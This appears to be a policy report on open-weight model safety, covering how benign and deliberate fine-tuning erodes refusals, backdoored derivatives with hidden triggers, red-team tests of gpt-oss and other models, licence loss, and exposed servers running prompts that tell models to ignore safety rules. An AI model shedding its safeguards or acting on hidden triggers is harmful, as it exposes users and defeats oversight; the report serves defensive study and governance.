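Gomes proposes building some of the control into the chips. A chip could produce a verifiable record of which workload it ran and limit large unapproved workloads. In principle, this would make misuse visible even when the weights are public. Existing chips do not have these functions, and replacing them would take years. Gomes acknowledges that hardware that reports on its owner threatens civil liberties. He also proposes an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

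Governments could instead pay for safer open models. The House chairs want the US to build up its own open models, and Gomes suggests subsidising access to monitored cloud services to keep more users where auditors can see them. Public money could also fund the documentation and repeated testing that developers have little commercial reason to provide. This would help the dental software company more than a ban would, because it could choose a model that came with tests suited to its work and a source of updates.

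Companies would still have to choose that model over stronger or cheaper ones. The House chairs found that American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, and a subsidised alternative would have to compete on those terms every few months. The subsidised model could not displace models that criminals had already downloaded. Its safeguards might also be lost when the dental software company trained it on the company's own conversations.

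## Experiments on how adapting a model changes its safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer wants to keep them and the training data contain nothing harmful. In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share rated 5.

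After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. The Llama 2 runs used Meta's recommended settings, so a developer who followed the official instructions could expect similar results. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards further. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals on other topics.

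### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A language model gets most of its abilities from training on huge amounts of text, some of which would help it answer a harmful request. Safety training comes later and makes a small change to this general model. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), it acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. The model usually continues an answer the way it began, so an opening apology tends to lead to a refusal and an opening "Step 1" to further instructions.

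Fine-tuning then changes the same weights again. For each example in the new data, training reduces the quantity

−log p(answer | request)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the data. In the dental software company's support conversations, nearly every answer helps the person who asked. Nothing in the formula rewards refusing a harmful request, so nothing stops the training from altering the weights that refusals depend on.

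Fine-tuning that moderately weakens a model's tendency to refuse can greatly increase its harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of refusing a harmful request is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is how strongly the model favours opening with a refusal. If fine-tuning lowers s from 4 to 1, refusals fall from 98% to 73% and harmful answers rise from 2% to 27%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises a related account, in which a safety-trained model's weights lie in a "safe basin" and training for a new task pushes them out when the best weights for that task lie outside it.

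Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model might forget its safety training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that a fine-tuned model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each original model, they built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

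At the end of the request, the probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly at least 99.87% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. In versions with weakened refusals, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

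The distinction between harmful and harmless therefore survives fine-tuning but leads to refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a geometric argument, and adds that this would also explain why refusals can be recovered. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information the model's internal activity carries, which may differ from what the model uses.

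### Results on newer models

Cao and colleagues also provide the largest replication of the 2023 result. They used three datasets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two narrower ones, GSM8K for school maths problems and MedQA for medical exam questions. Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

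Across the seven main models, training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. Training on maths and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised it by 23 to 35 points. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened safeguards more than LoRA did. The two models that Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned then complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

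Refusals also weaken early in training. In the runs that weakened them, compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after about 200 examples (25 of the 200 training steps). The dental software company, with eight years of conversations, probably has many more examples than that.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on code had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B but nearly eliminated refusals in Llama 3.2 3B, so the type of data alone is a poor predictor of how much refusals will fall.

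| Study | Base model | Harmless training data | What it counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | Most harmful answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | Most harmful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions (LoRA) | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.7% | 34–59% |
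| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, medical exams (LoRA) | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | General instructions (LoRA) | Compliance with harmful requests | 2.1% | 13–22% |
| Seth and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Code | Refusals, seven-test average | 78.1% | 13.6% |
| Seth and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Code | Refusals, seven-test average | 65.5% | 65.2% |
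| Seth and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | Refusals, seven-test average | 80.3% | 77.5% |

The maths results conflict with those of *RefusalGuard* (2026), in which LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same dataset and found almost no change in safety. *RefusalGuard* proposes a method for preserving refusals, so its authors had a reason to look for settings in which ordinary training weakens them, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

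Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each experiment once, with one configuration, and that different AI judges can score the same answer differently. When Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with different random seeds, compliance for the same model and data varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their smaller differences mean little. The choice of benchmark can affect results even more than the random seed. After medical fine-tuning, Seth and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

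Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat the loss as an inherent trade-off and write that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". The later results don't support "inevitably", since several models kept their refusals after maths training. But the paper's theory also takes into account the similarity between datasets, which may explain why maths problems do less damage than general instructions. Support conversations, with free-form questions and helpful replies, look more like general instructions.

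### Medical and financial assistants

The evidence closest to the dental software company's plan comes from models adapted to a profession. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Cao and colleagues had mostly found no such loss after training on medical exam questions, so conversational medical data may be riskier, though the two teams also used different models and settings.

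Two comparisons of existing medical models with their general-purpose originals found that several of the medical models were less safe, though not all. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of conversations with several turns, gave Qwen3 8B a safety score of 5.60 and its medical derivative 4.50. The drop was larger at 32 billion parameters, from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The UltraMedical results suggest that a careful developer can specialise a model without making it less safe.

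A medical product needs more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3 8B with a medically fine-tuned version on six properties, including how they handled contradictory information, the order of events, and patients from different demographic groups. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six. A dental assistant built on such a model might refuse every request for malware but still miss that a patient has mentioned an allergy twice and denied it once.

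Seth and colleagues' financial example is the most useful warning against relying on general safety tests. They trained a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decisions improved by their measure. Refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop a developer might accept. On prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8% to zero, and the share of answers that used protected attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. Fine-tuning therefore worsened an existing weakness, and a general safety test would have missed both the weakness and most of the change.

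### How the safeguard-removal gap grows with scale

The experiments above concern models that lose refusals by accident. People can also remove refusals on purpose, which makes it important to know what a model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They work at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling for Thinking Machines.

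An ideal test would ask dangerous questions and have experts grade the answers, but publishing such a test would itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two simpler measures instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions in biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of questions a model answers from a set of 1,111 openly harmful ones about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safeguard-removal gap is the increase in accuracy multiplied by compliance after someone removes the safeguards.

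In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. If both the smallest and the largest model reached 95%, their effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, it stayed below 0.05 for nearly every size. In tests of the released versions alone, the 1-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models would therefore have looked about equally harmless.

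The product is a rough measure. A model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing at random among four options. The growth with model size is more informative than any single value. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their method would overstate the danger if models answer harmful questions less competently than the harmless ones in the test, and that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern.

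Both families date from 2024, and newer measurements are scattered. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 paper by Yong and colleagues, in which about $500 of fine-tuning removed the safeguards of Kimi K2.5 and left nearly all its capabilities intact. This is a second-hand account of one model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a cost below $200 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a far weaker model. The cost of removing safeguards seems to have stayed in the hundreds of dollars while the capabilities this unlocks have become more valuable. Thinking Machines published no scores for Inkling, so it adds no figure.

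For hacking, the gap may have become less important. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, so on those there was almost nothing to remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of deliberate alteration before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

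In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers played this role, using the company's own training methods to produce versions that almost never refused and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

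The alteration made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all, while the altered version exceeded the human expert baseline. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. In tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

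The extra training had little effect on hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

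OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so in that respect the comparison with other open models was strict on gpt-oss. The comparison with the High threshold is harder to assess because the training data were fairly small and the surrounding software was simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

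METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully addressed five of the six urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Readers can see that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

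METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss. Its review also left out some derivatives, such as a heavily retrained version that a biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might publish for others to build on. With open weights, a start-up could do this without intending any harm.

The hacking results are already dated. No version of gpt-oss could solve a simulated network unaided in August 2025, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten runs. The finding that deliberate fine-tuning added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability is weak evidence about models with much stronger general skills, because gpt-oss lacked those skills.

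### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

A fall in refusals can look the same on a benchmark whether someone caused it by accident or on purpose, but a developer has different options for addressing each case.

When the dental software company weakens Ergo's refusals by accident, it wants them back and still has the original model for comparison. A large loss is easy to detect: if the fine-tuned model complies with 20% of harmful requests, a test of 20 requests has about a 99% chance of catching at least one harmful answer. If the company repeated this test after every change, it would catch most accidents of this size, as long as the requests suited the product.

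Repair is less certain. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time after training, compared with 31.8% without those examples. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Seth and colleagues restored part of the clinical assistant's refusals in under five seconds by adjusting its weights, raising its HarmBench refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%. But when they applied another adjustment at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the model's score on medical questions collapsed, so a developer who didn't retest after the repair could have deployed a worse model than the one it was trying to fix.

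This skill doesn't help when someone else deliberately removes the safeguards from another copy of the model. Qi and colleagues also deliberately removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, for less than 20 cents in fees, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Only the upstream developer's release decision, safeguards that survive tampering, or defences outside the model could help in such cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well such technical safeguards work in the real world.

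Accidental and deliberate weakening of safeguards can combine when a model changes hands. A well-meaning company may publish a derivative with accidentally weakened refusals, which a criminal can then use without having to remove the safeguards. A careful company may also build on a derivative that someone else has sabotaged. Qi and colleagues created a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, a rate low enough to pass many audits, and to 63.3% when the request contained a hidden trigger. Testers would notice a derivative whose safeguards are openly missing, but could easily miss this one. Choosing a base model from a known source offers some protection and takes less skill than finding a trigger.

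### What changes in a working product

Most of these experiments send harmful requests to a model without any external safeguards, so their results don't show how much protection remains when a developer adds them. The dental software company, for example, could put a guard model in front of its assistant. If fine-tuning left the assistant complying with 22% of harmful requests and the guard model independently blocked 90% of harmful requests, about 2% would get a harmful answer. The two layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a request worded innocently enough to get past one may also get past the other.

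A narrow use changes which harms are likely. People seldom ask a booking assistant how to build a weapon, and someone who wants to know can download a more capable model. The assistant is much more likely to give wrong advice about sedation or reveal another patient's appointment, and most of the refusal benchmarks cover neither. Laboratory results can therefore overstate some of a product's risks and understate others. The lending assistant, for example, passed a general test but failed on fair lending.

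Human review could catch some of these errors. A receptionist who approves each change to the diary would notice a double booking, but might not recognise bad medical advice in a fluent reply. Seth and colleagues measured the lending assistant's answers, but not what a loan officer would have done with them.

The experiments also don't show how many products have this problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. It evaluated 14, including some chosen because their makers had deliberately made them unsafe, so the average is weak evidence about the rest. Companies also keep many fine-tuned models private, so researchers can't test them. The models in use may also be much larger than those tested. The largest model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned has 32 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

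## Audits, surveys and field studies of downstream developers

Experiments show that fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals, but not whether the companies that fine-tune models check for this. Most of the evidence about these companies is indirect. Researchers have read the documentation that developers publish with their models, traced licences from one model to the next, and scanned the internet for publicly accessible servers. The closest thing to a survey is a series of workshops on monitoring that CAISI held in 2025. None of this work used a representative sample of organisations that run open-weight models, so it doesn't show what share of them test, filter or monitor those models.

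The strongest evidence shows that developers often can't find out what a model is or what its makers allow. Scans also show that many thousands of owners leave out basic access controls. There is little direct evidence about testing and filtering, and none of the studies measured how many developers install a corrected model.

### What model cards contain

Developers on Hugging Face usually publish a model card, a page that describes the model and explains how to use it. Chae and colleagues, who work at two Korean universities and the internet company Naver, examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026. The Korean government funded the work.

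| Item | Models with it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The audit's safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because the method is loose. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in 12 risk categories from a NIST framework for generative AI, and counted a card in a category if it contained at least one matching word. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256); and harmful bias (183).

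The word lists include very ordinary terms such as "capabilities", which counts towards both security and weapons even when a card is only advertising a model's "reasoning capabilities". The lists leave out "jailbreak", "refusal" and "red-teaming", which a card with real test results would probably contain. The counts therefore can't show that half of the cards discuss weapons, that anyone tested the models, or that the cards are accurate. The paper doesn't define "safety-specific fields" separately, so the 75.2% may have the same weakness.

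The researchers found that the safety sections of model cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail. Few cards disclose in any standard way whether a developer trained the model on another model's answers, so readers can't tell where its refusals came from. The number of safety keywords in a card had almost no relationship with the model's downloads, so choosing a popular model doesn't help. The number depended more on the developer, with many keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

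If the dental software company gets only a general warning, it has no baseline. It could find that its fine-tuned assistant refuses 80% of harmful requests and not know whether the original model refused 82% or 99%. Testing the original too would take little work, but the company might not think to do it.

### Why use policies and permissive licences conflict

An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a developer prohibits. In the same sample, 61.4% of models had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose. Apache 2.0 grants these rights without requiring the user to accept anything, and it lists all the conditions for redistribution. A separate policy that prohibits medical use, for example, contradicts a permission the user already has. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

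Users may also never see the policy. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that are behind a link and that users didn't have to accept. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, so the researchers didn't count it. Including the Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, would have nearly doubled the share with a policy, to about 40%, but wouldn't have made Alibaba's policy any easier to enforce.

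Some developers avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. Such licences covered 17.8% of the 500 models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reported an earlier count across Hugging Face, in which 12.1% of models had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. With a restrictive licence, the dental software company can at least find out whether it may offer medical advice, even if the upstream developer can't check that the company complies.

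### Use restrictions in derivative models

A restriction in the original licence also has to reach people who build on a derivative. Fine-tuning copies a model's abilities automatically, but someone has to copy the licence terms by hand. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens, using an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They work at Peking University and other universities in China and the US.

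They began with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A step is one act of fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise adapting a model. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, or roughly

share after h steps = 2^(−h / 1.31)

By this formula, about 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

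Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public documents which terms apply to a model. This test is harder, because a model with a clear licence still fails if any of its ancestors lacks one. Of the models one step from the original, 38% passed. The share was above half at some depths between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The researchers call seven steps the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80% of models are no longer auditable. The one-step figure matters more in practice, because most derivatives are a few steps from the original.

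For comparison, the researchers followed strict open-source licences through Python packages. Average strictness fell by more than half within two steps, then levelled off. They attribute the difference to the fact that software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. The comparison is rough because the software analysis measured how strict a licence was, while the model analysis measured whether a restriction was visible at all.

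They then simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. A rule that derivatives inherit their parents' terms would not move the horizon if it were enforced on fewer than half of the unlabelled models, because many model families have no stated terms to inherit. A rule that every model must declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to about 20 steps on average when applied to 75% of the unlabelled models. But the simulation treated models with nothing to inherit as restricted, so some of that gain would come from restrictions that no original developer chose.

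Even more licence restrictions are lost in the last step, from a model to a product. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) at Queen's University in Canada traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. AI-specific licences, many of which prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decisions, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the model's licence category.

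The figure shows how little someone would learn about the restrictions from the application's page. It doesn't prove that 314 developers broke the terms, because an application's licence mainly covers its own code, and a program that only calls a model may not have to repeat the model's terms. The sample is also narrow, because Jewitt and colleagues could trace only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data.

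Suppose the dental software company had started from someone else's fine-tuned model that was labelled MIT, although the original licence prohibited medical decisions. The company could read the label carefully and still miss the restriction, which may still bind it. Xu and colleagues measured only what the public can see, so their findings don't show whether a court would enforce the restriction.

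### Which model is it?

Developers sometimes do not disclose even the name of the original model. Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, released a model without disclosing that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An independent developer found the connection in Cursor's API responses within hours, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an article on a personal website. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that the omission was a mistake, and Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership. Until the connection was revealed, Cursor's customers could not have known to look up outside tests of Kimi K2.5.

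A company can be in the same position with its own supplier. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a firm that pays a vendor for fine-tuning and wants to check that the vendor used the agreed base model, at first and in later updates. The base model affects security because attack prompts developed against it work better on its derivatives than prompts developed against an unrelated model. One method of detecting hidden backdoors is also less reliable without the base model's weights. The dental software company did its own fine-tuning on a model it downloaded from Amazon's page, so it avoids this problem as long as it records which version it used.

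### Testing after a change

None of these studies counted how many developers retest a model after fine-tuning it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an analysis of discussions on Hugging Face, gives a weak indication of what concerns developers. Among comments about using models, 61 were about calling a model from code, 60 about deployment, 49 about fine-tuning and 5 about licensing. These counts are consistent with safety testing being an afterthought, but a lack of forum discussion is poor evidence that nobody tests. People ask for help when they are stuck, and they are more likely to notice a model that won't start than one whose refusals have weakened.

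Workshops are a better source on why testing is hard. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines notes from three workshops in April and May 2025 with a review of 87 papers. It gives total attendance as over 250, but the figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. At the largest, about 42 of the 157 people identified themselves as deployers or distributors and about 84 as academic researchers, and some chose several roles. The report covers closed models as well as open ones. It lists obstacles but doesn't count how many organisations face each one, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

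Attendees said they lacked good reference answers to test against and weren't sure what baseline to compare results with. Both problems get worse in a specialised product. Developers can test refusals with a public list of harmful requests, but to test advice about sedation they need a dentist to write the right answers. Rao and colleagues also found that metrics designed for one use often don't transfer to another, which makes it hard to sell a standard tool.

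Developers who inherit an already modified model have an additional difficulty. Seth and colleagues designed their software to help the company that fine-tuned a model detect and repair weakened refusals. They based their repair advice on models they had damaged themselves, and they leave open whether it works on a model that someone else modified and that comes without training records.

### Filtering

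The evidence on filters is also sparse, and the most relevant test has a commercial sponsor. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which it had commissioned from Superagent.sh. The study compared the three open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The testers accessed DeepSeek and Kimi through their developers' own interfaces, and Nvidia's Nemotron through the host Together AI.

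On public benchmarks, two of the three open models did about as well as Claude. The testers then had an AI agent invent attacks and adjust them to each model's weaknesses, and the scores of all three open models fell far more than Claude's. The agent tried only about 60 attacks per model and chose different ones each time, so the exact scores mean little. The testers think the filters around Claude explain most of the difference, but they didn't test this. The open models' interfaces seem to have added little protection, since the testers mention only three prompts, all sent to Kimi, that a provider blocked before the model saw them.

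Many of the failures would have got past a filter that screens only the model's answers. In these cases the answer was harmless, but the model's written reasoning, which the interface also returned, contained a secret or the prohibited instructions. The dental software company would have to filter the reasoning too, or make sure that neither the chat window nor the support staff's logs display it.

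A company that relies on its host's filters needs to know what they block. Testers could check this by sending the same requests to the same model at several hosts. Ubicloud's testers reached each open model through only one interface, so they compared models but didn't test how hosts differ.

### Monitoring and exposed servers

Internet scans provide the largest body of evidence on how people run open models themselves. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet, to find computers running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own machine. By default, only the machine itself can reach Ollama, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days (The Hacker News, January 2026).

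Far fewer hosts were online at any one time. The scanners saw 36% of all the hosts exactly once, and a core of about 23,000, or 13%, accounted for 76% of all observations. This helps explain why an individual researcher's scan, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found only about 25,000 hosts. Of these, 7,600 were in the EU and let strangers make changes without a password. A third scan, by the security company Intruder, covered about a million exposed AI services. Intruder selected many of them because their web addresses began with terms such as "ai" or "llm", so this isn't a random sample either.

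Strangers can use such a server at the owner's expense, for example to write phishing messages. If the model has access to company files, they may be able to read those files through it. Over 48% of the hosts that SentinelLABS found advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model operate other software, but their owners may not have connected them to anything valuable.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, though the scanners could see only some prompts. Among exposed servers, carelessness seems much more common than deliberate removal of safeguards, at least judging by the prompts. Owners who watched their traffic would probably have noticed strangers using their machines, so long-lasting exposure suggests that many owners don't monitor at all.

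The scans can't show how typical this is of businesses. About 56% of the hosts were on networks that include home internet providers, so many probably belong to hobbyists. The scans also miss companies that keep their servers behind a firewall, and nobody knows how many there are. Companies that sell security services published two of the scans.

Even a careful operator finds monitoring difficult. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits society. One attendee said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others worried about privacy. The dental software company has the same privacy problem. It chose open weights partly to keep patients' conversations private, but its staff would have to read some of them to find bad advice.

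Review also takes time every day. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and a filter flags 2% of them. Reading those 40 conversations at three minutes each takes two hours. If only two of the day's conversations contain a real problem, at least 38 of the 40 flags are false alarms, and a busy employee may soon stop reading carefully.

### Incidents and fixes

Monitoring is useful only if someone knows what to do with the results. Workshop attendees were unsure what should happen after a monitor detects something abnormal, and they didn't know where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that some organisations may lack the expertise to recognise an attack on their AI system.

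Outsiders who find an exposed server can't always help. If it is at a cloud company, the company can contact the customer or switch the machine off, but if it is in someone's home, there may be nobody with both the owner's address and the authority to act. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method.

There is least evidence about the job of adopting fixes. In the scans, the average number of models on a host rose from three to four during 2025, and machines on home networks tended to accumulate models that they seldom ran. Owners apparently add new models without deleting old ones, but this doesn't show whether the models they use have known flaws.

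Slow updates would be harmful because so many people run the same files. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure, and 48% of the hosts had a model in the same compressed format. A flaw in how that format handles certain text could affect many of these hosts at once.

Owners may be easier to notify about a fix than about a licence restriction. Xu and colleagues identified over a million links between parent models and derivatives, and their method's results closely matched an AI judge's on a sample. Hugging Face could use such links to notify the publishers of affected derivatives. It could not reach the dental software company this way because the company never published its fine-tuned model.

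### When a host runs the model

Most exposed servers run small models. The most common size, found on 26% of servers, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Businesses that want the largest models often use hosting providers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these providers, offered Kimi K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot published the model's weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that most of them charged the same as Moonshot.

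A host takes full responsibility for providing the hardware, updating the server software and controlling who can connect, so its customers are unlikely to leave a model server open to outsiders, as some Ollama users did. It can also replace a flawed standard model for all its customers at once, but it can't do the same for the dental software company's own fine-tuned version.

A company that uses a host needs less skill in running servers but just as much in testing its product. A host that screens for malware requests won't notice that the assistant gave the wrong fasting time before sedation, because that mistake looks like an ordinary answer. The company also needs to ask the host what it filters, how long it keeps conversations and whom it will tell about a problem. It shouldn't assume the filters are strong, since the safeguards on Moonshot's own service weren't.

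### Why the work goes undone

Rao and colleagues put the obstacles they found into five groups: methods, visibility, pace of change, incentives, and resources. The last group combines money, computing power and staff, which are worth separating because a grant for computing time will not help a company that has nobody to interpret the results.

| What is missing | Where it shows | What would help |
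|---|---|---|
| Information | Cards without test results, lost licence terms, undisclosed base models | Disclosure by upstream developers, records kept by repositories |
| Skill | Difficulty hiring and training staff, servers open by mistake | Training, shared specialists, safer default settings |
| Money | Daily human review | Cheaper tools, pooled services, subsidies |
| Computing power | Small, compressed models on ordinary machines | Hosted or shared computing |
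| Incentive | Few rewards for monitoring or reporting incidents | Liability, purchasing rules, customers who ask |

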